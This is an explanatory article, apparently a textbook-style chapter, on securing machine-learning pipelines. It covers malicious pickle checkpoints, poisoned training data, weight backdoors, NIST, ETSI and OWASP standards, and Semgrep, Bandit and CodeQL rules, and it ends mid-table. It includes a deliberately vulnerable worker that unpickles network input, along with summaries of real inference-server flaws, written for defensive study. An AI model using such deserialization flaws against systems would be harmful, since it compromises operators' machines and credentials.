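# Secure coding standards and static and dynamic analysis for machine-learning pipelines

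## What a machine-learning pipeline contains and what analysis can check

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns data and code into a trained model and serves that model to users. Every step takes in files and produces new ones. These files, called artifacts, include datasets, scripts, configuration files, container images (bundles of a program with the libraries it needs) and checkpoints (saved files that hold the numbers, or weights, a model has learned). An attacker who controls one artifact may be able to run code on the team's machines, steal data or change what the model does.

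Secure coding standards are written rules that keep known kinds of mistakes out of programs, such as a rule against passing untrusted text to a command shell. Static analysis examines code or files without running them. Dynamic analysis runs the code, or loads the files, and observes what happens. These practices were developed for ordinary software, and a pipeline contains a lot of it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a reference stack of 48 open-source projects in production use, which pulled in 11,508 packages through its dependencies and came to roughly 392 million lines of code. But a pipeline also contains things that no programmer wrote line by line, most importantly the model's weights, and analyzing these requires adapting or replacing the older methods.

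### From web images to a running service

The running example is a small team that wants a service to find objects in photographs. Training a detector from scratch costs too much, so the team downloads an object-detection checkpoint from a public hub, a website where people share models (Hugging Face is the largest). An engineer fine-tunes the checkpoint, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case images gathered from the web. The engineer does this in a notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with its output. The team stores the result in an internal registry, a catalogue of its own model versions, and serves it over HTTP. A client sends a photograph and gets back a list of boxes and labels.

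Data, code or files cross a trust boundary at several points in the pipeline. A trust boundary is a point where they pass from people outside the team's control into a system the team controls, or from a less privileged system into a more privileged one.

The first crossing is data collection, when a script fetches images from other people's websites. The artifact is a folder of raw images, ideally with a record of where and when the script found each one. Site owners can change the content at an address at any time, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no version number changes on the team's side when they do. Large datasets are also hard to inspect. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion samples that many image generators depend on.

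Preparation turns the folder into a labeled dataset. Scripts drop duplicates and resize pictures, annotators draw boxes around objects, and someone splits the result into training and test sets. If the annotators work for an outside firm, their labels cross a trust boundary too. The images cross one again when a decoding library parses bytes that strangers chose. Changing one filtering or routing rule in the configuration can also alter the makeup of the dataset without any change to the training code.

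The most exposed boundary in the example is the training step, where the downloaded checkpoint enters the notebook. Some checkpoint formats, including Python's built-in pickle format, allow a file to run code as it loads. Some models also come with Python files. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that once the user agrees to trust these files, they run with the same privileges as any other local Python program. In a notebook, that usually means access to the engineer's datasets and cloud credentials. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICKLEBALL* that companies also reach public hubs through corporate mirrors, which are local copies, so a checkpoint may pass through an extra step before it reaches the notebook. The training step produces a new, fine-tuned checkpoint.

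The registry then stores that checkpoint, and the boundary lies between everyone who can write to the registry and every machine that loads from it. Registries commonly keep a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since it was registered, but not how it was made. An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing fingerprints. Nobody can expect a match from repeating the fine-tuning, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights even on the same machines.

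Packaging puts the checkpoint, serving code, configuration and libraries into one container image. Most of the image's contents come from an external base image and public package repositories, and the build system stores passwords to nearly every other system. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the automated build system of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, to publish a release that stole cloud credentials and login keys from the machines that installed it.

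The last boundary is at the serving stage, between the server and anyone who can send it a request. The artifacts at this stage are the logs and the serving configuration, which can redirect traffic to another model version without any change to the model file. Teams often use logged requests in later rounds of training, so a photograph that a stranger uploads may become training data.

### Attackers and honest mistakes

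The boundaries help identify who might attack. A malicious publisher can copy a well-known detector, add a harmful payload and upload the result as an improved version. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A publisher can also attack without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a developer who pairs a benign model with altered wrapper code and metadata and uploads the bundle again.

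An attacker who hijacks a respected maintainer's account has an easier time, because users trust the account's download counts and verified badges. A third route is to tamper with the downloaded file. *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating artifacts when they load, considers changes made in transit, on the user's storage and at a compromised hub. Local caches need particular care because, as Siddiq and colleagues observe, an altered copy in a cache can keep running the attacker's code at each load, with no further network traffic, while the original on the hub remains clean.

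A user of the finished service can attack it without any of this access, by sending the server either a malformed image that crashes the decoder or a request field that the server handles unsafely.

Honest mistakes can do the same damage as deliberate attacks. Siddiq and colleagues list unsafe start-up code, passwords written into source files and insecure calls to dependencies among the things that well-meaning model publishers leave behind. In the example, the engineer might paste a cloud key into a notebook cell and then share the notebook, giving the key to anyone who reads it. Or a colleague might reorder the list of object names in a configuration file, causing the service to label pedestrians as traffic cones. An attacker with write access to that file could do the same on purpose. A useful check therefore looks for the dangerous condition, whatever the motive. Motive does matter when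 measuring how well the check works, because an attacker can study it and work around it. A tool that catches most accidental faults may therefore catch few deliberate ones.

### Reading without running, and running to see

MITRE's catalogue entry *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* describes the usual method for static analysis of source code. The tool models how data and control move through a program, then searches for paths from "sources", where input arrives, to "sinks", where it reaches something sensitive such as the operating system. For example, if the team's server takes a file name from an HTTP request and opens that file four functions later, a static analyzer can trace the file name from the request to the point where the file is opened, without starting the server. Static analysis can also examine files that are not source code. For instance, a tool can list the functions that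 a checkpoint would import, without loading the checkpoint.

For dynamic analysis, the team could load the downloaded checkpoint on an isolated machine and record every file it opens and every network connection it attempts. This gives direct evidence of what the checkpoint does, but only during that run. A payload may stay inactive until a certain date, or until it is loaded on a machine that looks like a production server. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) applied run-time detection to 84 malicious model files and found that some showed no malicious behavior when run. Static analysis can cover paths that no test run takes, so it can also raise an alarm about a path that no real input could reach.

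Static and dynamic analysis of a pipeline overlap most often at deserialization, which rebuilds objects in memory from a saved file or message. Loading the checkpoint in the notebook turns bytes back into a detector with layers and weights, and the HTTP server also deserializes when it unpacks a structured request. MITRE gives the example of a server that unpacks a pickle-format login token before checking its signature. A remote user can build a token that starts a command shell during unpacking, before the signature check can reject it.

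### Counting a check's errors

Any check that sorts files or code into harmful and harmless makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the tool flags. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one involving a benign checkpoint of YOLO11, a popular object detector. The checkpoint imports `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, to find the detector's own prediction method. Attackers use `getattr` too, so a scanner that checks only the function's name flags the checkpoint. A false negative is a harmful item that the tool passes as safe, such as a checkpoint that connects to an attacker's machine when it is loaded.

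There is also a third outcome, in which the tool crashes or cannot open the file and gives no verdict. Scanning coverage measures how often a tool avoids this. Qin and colleagues calculate the two error rates only over files that a scanner finished:

- scanning coverage = files with a verdict ÷ all files
- false-positive rate = harmless files flagged ÷ harmless files with a verdict
- false-negative rate = harmful files passed ÷ harmful files with a verdict

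A hypothetical example shows why these figures should be considered together. A team's registry holds 510 checkpoints, 10 of them harmful. A scanner classifies 408 of them, 400 harmless and 8 harmful, so its coverage is 80%. It flags 20 of the harmless files, a false-positive rate of 5%, and passes 2 of the harmful ones, a false-negative rate of 25%. If the team also loads the files the scanner could not read, which include the other 2 harmful ones, it will have loaded 4 of the 10 harmful checkpoints, or 40%. Of the 26 alarms the team must investigate, 20 are false, because harmful files are so rare that even a low false-positive rate produces most of the alarms.

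### Names for weaknesses and vulnerabilities

Two public lists give security staff a common vocabulary. One is CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which catalogues types of mistake. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on October 28, 2026, contains 956 types. If the team's server unpacks a stranger's pickle file without adequate checks, the weakness is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data.

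A CVE identifier, by contrast, refers to one specific vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVE-2024-37032 is an example from the registry step. According to a copy of the CWE data on Hugging Face, a tool for managing language models failed to check the format of a value it received from an untrusted model registry, which let an attacker reach outside the intended folder. This is an old type of mistake, relative path traversal (CWE-23). A team can use the CVE number to check whether its installed software contains this particular instance.

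Most entries relevant to machine learning are equally familiar. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection from April 2026, lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue. Thirteen are general, including command injection, missing authorization and running with unnecessary privileges. Four are specific to the technology: poor handling of inputs altered to fool a recognizer, unvalidated output from generative models, prompt injection, and unsafe settings for generating output. The selection has no entry for poisoned training data or weights with hidden behavior. MITRE remarks that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses common in most kinds of software. This is a good reason to begin with ordinary checks, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining risks are small, because people mostly report problems they have names and tools for.

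### Where a fault can sit

For choosing a check, the location of a fault matters more than the pipeline step where it entered.

| Place | In the example | What static analysis can read | What dynamic analysis can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Download script, notebook, HTTP server | The full text, including paths that seldom run | Behavior on the paths that tests exercise |
| Native libraries | Image decoder, numerical routines in C and C++ | Source code or compiled code | Crashes and memory errors on generated inputs |
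| Model and configuration files | Downloaded checkpoint, list of object names, deployment settings | Contents and structure, if the tool understands the format | File, process and network activity while a program loads them |
| Learned weights and data | Fine-tuned weights, web images, labels | File structure, duplicates and simple statistics, but not what the weights will do | Outputs on the inputs that someone thinks to try |

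Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artifacts from "trained" ones, which explains the last row. A reader can work out how symbolic artifacts, such as scripts, container images and prompt templates, behave from their contents. Checkpoints are trained artifacts, and nobody can infer from inspection alone what their weights will do. A checkpoint file can have both kinds of fault. It may contain an instruction to run a command, which a suitable tool can find by reading the file, and it may also contain a learned backdoor, a response that appears only when a chosen pattern is in the image.

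General-purpose security tools developed around source code and native libraries for practical reasons. Programming languages have published grammars, so one parser can handle millions of projects. The dangerous operations are known in advance and few enough to list, such as starting a shell, opening a file, or writing past the end of a buffer. When a tool finds one, it can report the line for a programmer to change.

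Model and configuration files meet these conditions only in part. Their structure varies by format, and their effect depends on the program that loads them. They are also often distributed outside the code repository, which is where analyzers normally look. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* similarly notes that signed releases and locked dependency lists rarely cover templates and configuration metadata. Weights and training data meet almost none of the conditions. There is no list of forbidden values to check them against, and usually no exact specification of correct output, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may be faulty, sabotaged or typical. An ordinary analyzer that reads the team's notebook can therefore warn that the call to load a checkpoint is risky, but it never opens the checkpoint file.

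## Turning security standards into coding rules

A reviewer can object to a risky function call in a team's notebook only if the team has a rule against it. Official standards for secure development contain few such rules. They describe what an organization should do, such as train programmers and review code, but mostly let the organization decide what its code may contain.

### NIST's framework and its profile for AI models

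The main American text is NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, known as the SSDF and published as SP 800-218. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government agency that writes technical standards. The SSDF has four groups of practices:

- Prepare the Organization (PO) covers people, processes and tools.
- Protect the Software (PS) covers tampering and unauthorized access.
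- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) runs from design through coding to testing.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers flaws that remain in released software.

Each practice consists of numbered tasks. PW.5, for example, is the practice of writing source code securely, and PW.5.1 is a task within it.

In July 2024 NIST extended the framework with *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It is a "community profile", a version of the SSDF adapted to one field. The profile keeps nearly all the existing tasks, gives each a priority and attaches advice specific to AI. It also adds six tasks that version 1.1 of the SSDF lacks.

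| New task | Content | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PW.3.1 | Analyze data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it | High |
| PW.3.2 | Track where data came from, and record which data has no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples (inputs altered to mislead a model) in training and test data | Medium |
| PS.1.2 | Protect training, testing and fine-tuning data from unauthorized access and changes | High |
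| PS.1.3 | Protect weights and configuration parameters in the same way | High |
| PO.5.3 | Monitor software running in development environments for suspicious activity | High |

Some existing entries changed too. Practice PS.1 now covers data as well as code, and PO.5, on secure development environments, now includes model training environments. Task PS.3.2, on recording the origin of every component in a release, has new wording.

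Under PS.1.1, Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights, and suggest considering whether to bar people from them entirely. The engineer in the example, who opens a checkpoint in a notebook, has direct access. To follow the advice, the engineer would instead submit a training job to a separate system and get back only measurements of the result. A small team might reasonably decide that this costs too much. Booth and colleagues say the profile is not a checklist, and they expect organizations to adapt or omit items according to risk, cost and feasibility.

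The profile is intended for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. An object detector is probably neither, but the six new tasks apply to it just as well. The profile does not cover deployment or operation.

The task priorities are a poor guide to which rules to write first. Safe file formats for models appear under PW.6.1, a low-priority task about compilers and build tools, and only as something to consider. Yet a downloaded checkpoint in an unsafe format can run code on the engineer's machine.

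### Who has to follow it

Private organizations can use the profile voluntarily. It originated in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation ended the order's instructions to agencies but did not withdraw the profile. NIST also cites a 2014 law on federal information security as authority for the profile by Booth and colleagues, which was still listed on its website in May 2026.

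A 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office required companies that sold software to the government to attest that they followed certain SSDF practices. The office's director rescinded that policy on January 23, 2026, in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), calling its processes "unproven and burdensome" but giving no figures. Each agency now decides whether to ask vendors for the attestation.

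Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an industry group whose guidance is among the SSDF's sources, disagrees about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he argues that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements already. SAFECode's main complaint was that the attestation covered only a subset of the SSDF. The required practices also traced back to a presidential order of May 2021, three years before the profile added its tasks on weights and training data.

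A private team's obligation is most likely to come from a contract. Booth and colleagues suggest that buyers and producers agree on who performs each task and how each party will attest to it.

Such a contract should name the version as well as the task, because the SSDF is under revision. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* on December 17, 2025. The draft adds practices on continuous improvement (PO.6) and reliable software updates (PS.4), as well as new examples for several tasks, including PW.5.1. NIST planned to publish the final text by March 31, 2026, but its project page still listed version 1.1 as current on April 13. The profile's list of attacks is also becoming outdated, because it relies on an early edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy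 on November 9, with comments open until December 18.

### The European and OWASP standards

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), has 13 principles running from design to disposal. It covers systems with deep neural networks, including the team's detector. The team counts as both a "developer", because it adapts a model, and a "system operator", because it runs one.

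ETSI is more specific than the NIST profile about training data. Records should include at least the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection, so a team that later hears of a poisoning attack can check whether it holds the affected data. ETSI is vaguer about model weights. Developers must use "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential, whereas the NIST profile lists encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by several people and machines cut off from networks. ETSI also requires separate environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls to keep them apart.

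National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline did not oblige companies to comply. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. As in the United States, a customer can still require compliance in a contract.

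OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is closer to a checklist that a reviewer could use. OWASP is a nonprofit community best known for ranking web security flaws. Version 1.0 of the standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP intends every one to be testable. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2.

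A testable requirement can still leave the important decision open. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys or passwords an AI agent uses to identify itself to other systems. An auditor can check whether a schedule exists and whether the team keeps to it, but the requirement sets no maximum time between rotations, so a team that replaces its keys every ten years would pass.

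### What a coding standard adds

The rule sets from CERT and MISRA are coding standards in a narrower sense. CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has a C rule against calling `system()`, which passes text to a command shell. The rule comes with examples of code that breaks it and code that follows it. MISRA, a group that began in the British motor industry, bans C's standard functions for allocating memory. It also labels each of its C rules as decidable or undecidable, depending on whether a tool could in principle always determine correctly if code follows the rule.

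Task PW.5.1 of the SSDF is to follow all secure coding practices "appropriate to the development languages and environment". Task PW.7.2 is to review code against the organization's own secure coding standards, so an organization without such standards has nothing to review against. NIST deliberately left the specific coding rules open because it wrote the SSDF for all kinds of software and describes its practices as outcome-based.

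MISRA covers C and C++, and CERT's best-known sets cover C, C++ and Java, but the team writes nearly everything in Python. Adopting either standard whole therefore cannot fill the gap. The team has to decide which operations to forbid, where to allow exceptions and what evidence a reviewer should ask for.

### From requirement to rule

The advice on file formats under PW.6.1, for example, is to consider mechanisms that "reduce or eliminate vectors for the introduction of malicious content". Loading a pickle file is the most obvious such vector, so a first version of the rule might be "do not load pickle files from outside". A reviewer who sees `pickle.load(f)` cannot apply this rule, because the line does not show where `f` came from.

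The team can fix this by defining "outside" as any file that its own pipeline did not write, and by confining pickle loading to a single module. A reviewer can then check most code by searching for pickle calls outside that module, and has to trace only the files that reach it. The search must include functions that use pickle internally, such as `joblib.load` and pandas' `read_pickle`. Engineers will keep requesting exceptions unless the rule also gives them an alternative, such as asking the publisher for a format that holds only numbers.

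The table below lists the finished rule and ten others. "Machine" means that a tool can always determine whether the rule is met. "Partly" means that a tool or test covers some cases and a person decides the rest.

| Rule | Based on | CWE | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the loading module may call a pickle-based loader, and never on a file from outside | PW.6.1 | CWE-502 | Partly |
| Every download from a hub specifies a full commit identifier, never a branch or tag | PW.4.4 | CWE-494 | Machine |
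| The option to run Python files shipped with a model stays off | PW.4.4 | CWE-829 | Machine |
| No code calls `eval` or `exec`, whether on strings from configuration files or any others | PW.5.1 | CWE-95 | Machine |
| No password or key appears in source code, notebooks, notebook output or configuration | PO.5.1 | CWE-798 | Partly |
| Before loading a checkpoint, a program compares its hash with the registry's record and stops if they differ | PS.1.3 | CWE-354 | Partly |
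| Accounts that run notebooks cannot overwrite production models in the registry | PO.5.1 | CWE-732 | Machine |
| The server checks an upload's file size and pixel count before decoding it | PW.5.1 | CWE-770 | Partly |
| Every web image has a recorded address and download time | PW.3.2; ETSI 5.2.4-2.1 | None close | Machine |
| Someone who did not assemble the dataset examines a sample for planted or mislabeled images before training | PW.3.1 | None close | Judgement |
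| No detection on its own unlocks a door or grants access to a system | PW.1.1 | CWE-1039 | Judgement |

Tools can check several of the rules only because the rules make no exceptions. A tool can enforce a ban on evaluating any string as code by searching for two function names, whereas a ban limited to strings from configuration files would require it to trace every string to its origin. Developers lose little under the broader ban, because Python's `ast.literal_eval` can read plain values such as numbers and lists without running code.

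Code and data can also pass an automated check and still be unsafe or inaccurate. Pinning a download to a commit ensures that the team gets the same files each time, but those files may have been malicious from the start. A tool can confirm that every image has a recorded address and time, but not that either is correct. An insider can hide a call to `eval` from a text search by assembling the name from fragments while the program runs.

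Only one of MITRE's four AI-specific entries, CWE-1039 (altered inputs), applies to an object detector. The other three, CWE-1426 (unvalidated output from generative models), CWE-1427 (prompt injection) and CWE-1434 (unsafe generation settings), would become relevant if, for example, the team added a language model to write captions. The two rules about training data have no close CWE match, so a team that files its findings by CWE number needs its own label for findings under these rules, or they will be missing from its statistics.

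### One requirement, two compliant teams

Under PW.7.2, a high-priority task, Booth and colleagues recommend that each organization follow its own review policies and check every model for "malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and other security issues". Suppose two teams each scan the 510 checkpoints from the earlier example with the same scanner, which gives no verdict on 102 of them.

Team A's policy is to scan every file and block those that the scanner flags. It allows files without a verdict, so the team loads 4 harmful checkpoints, as before. Team B's policy also blocks files without a verdict. Team B loads only the 2 harmful checkpoints that the scanner wrongly passed, but it blocks 100 harmless files that Team A can use.

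The teams also understand "backdoor" differently, and the profile's glossary doesn't define it. To Team A, it means code that opens a connection to an attacker, which its scanner already looks for. To Team B, it means behavior hidden in the weights, so it also runs each detector on photographs with suspicious patterns added. Both teams can show an auditor a policy, a scan log and a list of issues, and can claim to have followed the recommendation.

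A more specific rule would separate them: "Only the scanning machine may open a checkpoint from outside until the approved scanner version has passed it. A missing verdict counts as a failure." An auditor can pick any downloaded checkpoint and ask for its log entry, and Team A will fail. Hidden behavior needs a separate rule that states which patterns to test, on how many photographs, and how large a change in the detector's output blocks a release. Neither Booth and colleagues nor ETSI supplies those numbers, so the team has to choose them and record its reasons.

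## Checking pipeline source code with static analyzers

Several of the team's rules ban a particular call, and a static analyzer can enforce these rules by reading the source code. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL all do this for Python. Bandit checks one expression or statement at a time, Semgrep matches larger patterns of code, and CodeQL follows data from one part of a program to another.

A short file is enough to show the difference. Suppose the team has split its service in two. A web front end receives the photographs and passes them to a worker program on a machine with a graphics card. The two programs exchange messages through ZeroMQ, a networking library, and the worker contains this code:

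```
 1  import pickle
 2  import zmq
 3
 4  def copy_settings(settings):
 5      data = pickle.dumps(settings)
 6      return pickle.loads(data)
 7
 8  def serve(detector):
 9      sock = zmq.Context().socket(zmq.REP)
10      sock.bind("tcp://*:5555")
11      while True:
12          message = sock.recv()
13          request = pickle.loads(message)
14          assert "image" in request
15          sock.send_json(detector(request["image"]))
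```

`pickle.dumps` turns a Python object into bytes. `pickle.loads` turns the bytes back into an object and runs any function call that the bytes specify. Line 6 is harmless because the program made those bytes itself one line earlier to copy an object. Line 13 is a serious vulnerability because it unpickles whatever arrives on port 5555. The address on line 10 accepts connections on every network interface, so anyone who can reach the port can run commands on the worker. A good analyzer would report line 13 but not line 6.

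### Bandit and the syntax tree

Bandit, an open-source checker for Python, parses each file into an abstract syntax tree, a nested representation of its statements and expressions. In the tree, line 13 is an assignment containing a call to `pickle.loads` with the argument `message`. Bandit checks each node against a list of risky constructs. Unlike a text search, it ignores comments, and it still recognizes the call if the file imports `pickle` under another name.

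Bandit reports four findings in the worker: the import on line 1 (check B403), the unpickling on lines 6 and 13 (B301), and the `assert` on line 14 (B101). It gives lines 6 and 13 the same warning because it does not trace where the argument came from.

Some of Bandit's checks are specific to machine learning. One of them, *B614*, covers `torch.load`, the function that loads checkpoints in PyTorch, and recommends either the option `weights_only=True` or the safetensors library. However, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0, that let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory, and potentially run code, even with the option on. The pipeline's source code is the same with or without the fix, so the team needs to check its package versions separately.

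### A Semgrep rule, line by line

Semgrep rules use patterns that look like the code they match. The rule below enforces the team's ban on unpickling outside the loading module.

```yaml
rules:
  - id: unpickle-outside-loading-module
    languages: [python]
    severity: HIGH
    message: Unpickling can run code. Use JSON or move this to the loading module.
    metadata:
      cwe: "CWE-502"
    patterns:
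      - pattern-either:
          - pattern: pickle.load(...)
          - pattern: pickle.loads(...)
          - pattern: $SOCKET.recv_pyobj(...)
      - pattern-not: pickle.loads(pickle.dumps(...))
    paths:
      exclude:
        - /pipeline/loading.py
```

Semgrep's *Rule syntax* defines the operators, which work as follows here.

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `rules` | Opens the list of rules in the file |
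| `id` | Names the rule in reports and in suppression comments |
| `languages` | Selects the Python parser |
| `severity` | Sets the urgency, from LOW to CRITICAL |
| `message` | Tells the programmer what is wrong and what to do |
| `metadata`, `cwe` | Attach the weakness number, so that the team can count findings by type |
| `patterns` | Requires every condition listed under it to hold |
| `pattern-either` | Accepts any one of the patterns listed under it |
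| `pattern: pickle.load(...)` | Matches unpickling from an open file; the three dots stand for any arguments |
| `pattern: pickle.loads(...)` | Matches unpickling from bytes |
| `pattern: $SOCKET.recv_pyobj(...)` | Matches a ZeroMQ method that receives and unpickles in one step; `$SOCKET` stands for any expression |
| `pattern-not` | Drops matches where the program unpickles bytes that it pickles in the same expression |
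| `paths`, `exclude` | Stop the rule from reporting anything in the listed files |
| `/pipeline/loading.py` | Names the one permitted module; the leading slash means the project's top folder |

Older rules use the severity levels INFO, WARNING and ERROR, which Semgrep's *Rule structure syntax* has since replaced.

The rule flags lines 6 and 13 of the worker. The exception for copying does not apply because the programmer wrote the copy on two lines, and the exception's pattern matches only a one-line copy. The team could add a two-line version, but somebody will eventually write the copy in another way. The pattern matches only the form of the code, while the safety of line 6 depends on where its data came from.

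Checking even a simple option can require a careful pattern. The security firm Trail of Bits published 11 rules for machine-learning libraries in 2022. *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* explains the firm's rule for `numpy.load`, which unpickles only if the caller sets `allow_pickle`. Python treats any nonzero number as true, so a rule that looked only for `allow_pickle=True` would miss `allow_pickle=1`. Trail of Bits therefore uses a regular expression that matches `True` or a positive whole number. The rule cannot determine whether `allow_pickle=options.legacy` is unsafe, because the value is set elsewhere.

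### Following data from source to sink

Taint analysis, the search for paths from sources to sinks, deals with the origin of data directly. The worker has one such path:

- **Source:** the bytes that `sock.recv()` returns on line 12.
- **Path:** the assignment to `message`, which line 13 then reads.
- **Sink:** the argument of `pickle.loads` on line 13.

Line 6 also contains a sink, but its data comes from `pickle.dumps` and no source leads to it, so a taint rule reports only line 13.

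Semgrep can do this if the rule replaces its `patterns` block with these lines:

```yaml
    mode: taint
    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: $SOCKET.recv(...)
    pattern-sinks:
      - pattern: pickle.loads(...)
```

A rule can also list sanitizers, which are functions that make tainted data safe. According to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, following data from one function to another requires the paid edition. The free edition finds the path above because it lies entirely inside `serve`. If the team moved line 13 into a helper function, the free edition would miss the path. For following data between files, Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB of memory per processor core.

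CodeQL, which GitHub maintains, can follow longer paths. It converts the whole code base into a database of functions, variables, control flow and data flow, then runs queries against it. GitHub's *Deserialization of user-controlled data* documents CodeQL's ready-made query for this weakness, which covers pickle, marshal and YAML. GitHub rates the query as high-precision and includes it in the standard set.

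The query depends on a list of known sources. GitHub's example of a source is an HTTP request, so a team that uses ZeroMQ should run the query on a file like the worker before relying on it. If CodeQL reports nothing, the team can add the source in a small configuration file, a beta feature described in GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for Python*. The entry gives the library's name, the path through it to the value that `recv` returns, and the kind of source.

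A data-flow path can also break between the source and the sink. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 5* examines a user's query for a web application that unpickles files uploaded by visitors. The query identified both the source and the sink but gave no results. CodeQL had stopped at `config_file.name`, because it does not assume that every attribute of a tainted object is tainted. After the author added a taint step for the attribute, CodeQL stopped again at `open()`, because a tainted file name does not usually mean that the file's contents are tainted. A second added step produced the finding. GitHub warns that the attribute step, which applies to any object with a `name` attribute, could cause false positives in everyday use.

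The results for the worker are:

| Line | Bandit | Semgrep pattern rule | Taint rule or query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, import | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| 6, harmless unpickling | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| 13, dangerous unpickling | Flags | Flags | Flags, if it treats `recv` as a source |
| 14, `assert` | Flags | Passes | Passes |

The taint query gives the best result here, but it can fail silently when its list of sources is incomplete. The pattern rule doesn't use such a list, so it will at least flag line 13 for review.

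### The same flaw in six inference servers

Line 13 is a simplified version of a real vulnerability. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, a company that sells run-time monitoring, found that Meta's Llama Stack received objects with ZeroMQ's `recv_pyobj()` on a socket that did not authenticate senders. The method calls `pickle.loads`, so the server's own code may not contain the word "pickle". Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, reports nearly identical code in several other inference servers, the programs that run trained models for users.

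Oligo attributes the vulnerability's spread to copying. SGLang's vulnerable file opens with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both projects for its Max Server. Oligo doesn't identify a file that Meta's or NVIDIA's developers copied, so they may have made the same mistake independently.

| Project | Identifier | State of the fix in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON replaced pickle in October 2024 |
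| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new default engine replaced the vulnerable one in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | The server checks an HMAC since May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | None given | Incomplete |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None given | Unfixed |

These fixes give different amounts of protection. JSON can express only plain values such as text, numbers and lists, not function calls. An HMAC is a keyed fingerprint that lets the receiver reject messages from anyone without the secret key, but someone who steals the key can still send a malicious pickle. A pattern rule would rightly still flag the unpickling call after the team adds an HMAC, and a reviewer would have to check how the team protects the key. In a taint rule, the team could declare the HMAC check a sanitizer.

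Replacing pickle with the msgpack data format is safe only if no extension to msgpack uses pickle. Trail of Bits has a rule for msgpack-numpy, an extension that uses pickle for arrays containing Python objects.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. This does not establish how many can be exploited, because a ZeroMQ socket may carry data in harmless formats. Because the flaw spread through copied code, one pattern for `recv_pyobj` finds it in every project that inherited it. A team that borrows code should run its own rules on the borrowed files too, even when they come from a well-known project.

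### What four tools found on five model hubs

The largest test of these analyzers on machine-learning code is the January 2026 study by Siddiq and colleagues. They collected repositories from five hubs and used a tag or file names to select those with custom loading code, the Python files that come with some models. The file names included the very common `__init__.py`, so some of the selected repositories may not need custom code. On Hugging Face, 1.74% of repositories qualified, and the monthly number of new qualifying repositories peaked at 4,898 in April 2025.

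Many files in these repositories never run during loading, so Siddiq and colleagues built a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. They started from the files that the loading library imports and kept only the code those files could reach. This reduced the number of Python files from 128,487 to 67,009, or 52% of the original number.

They then ran Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL on the remaining files, along with YARA, a malware detection tool that searches files for known strings and byte sequences. The last four columns give the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool flagged something.

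| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 75.00% | 12.50% | 0% | 75.00% |
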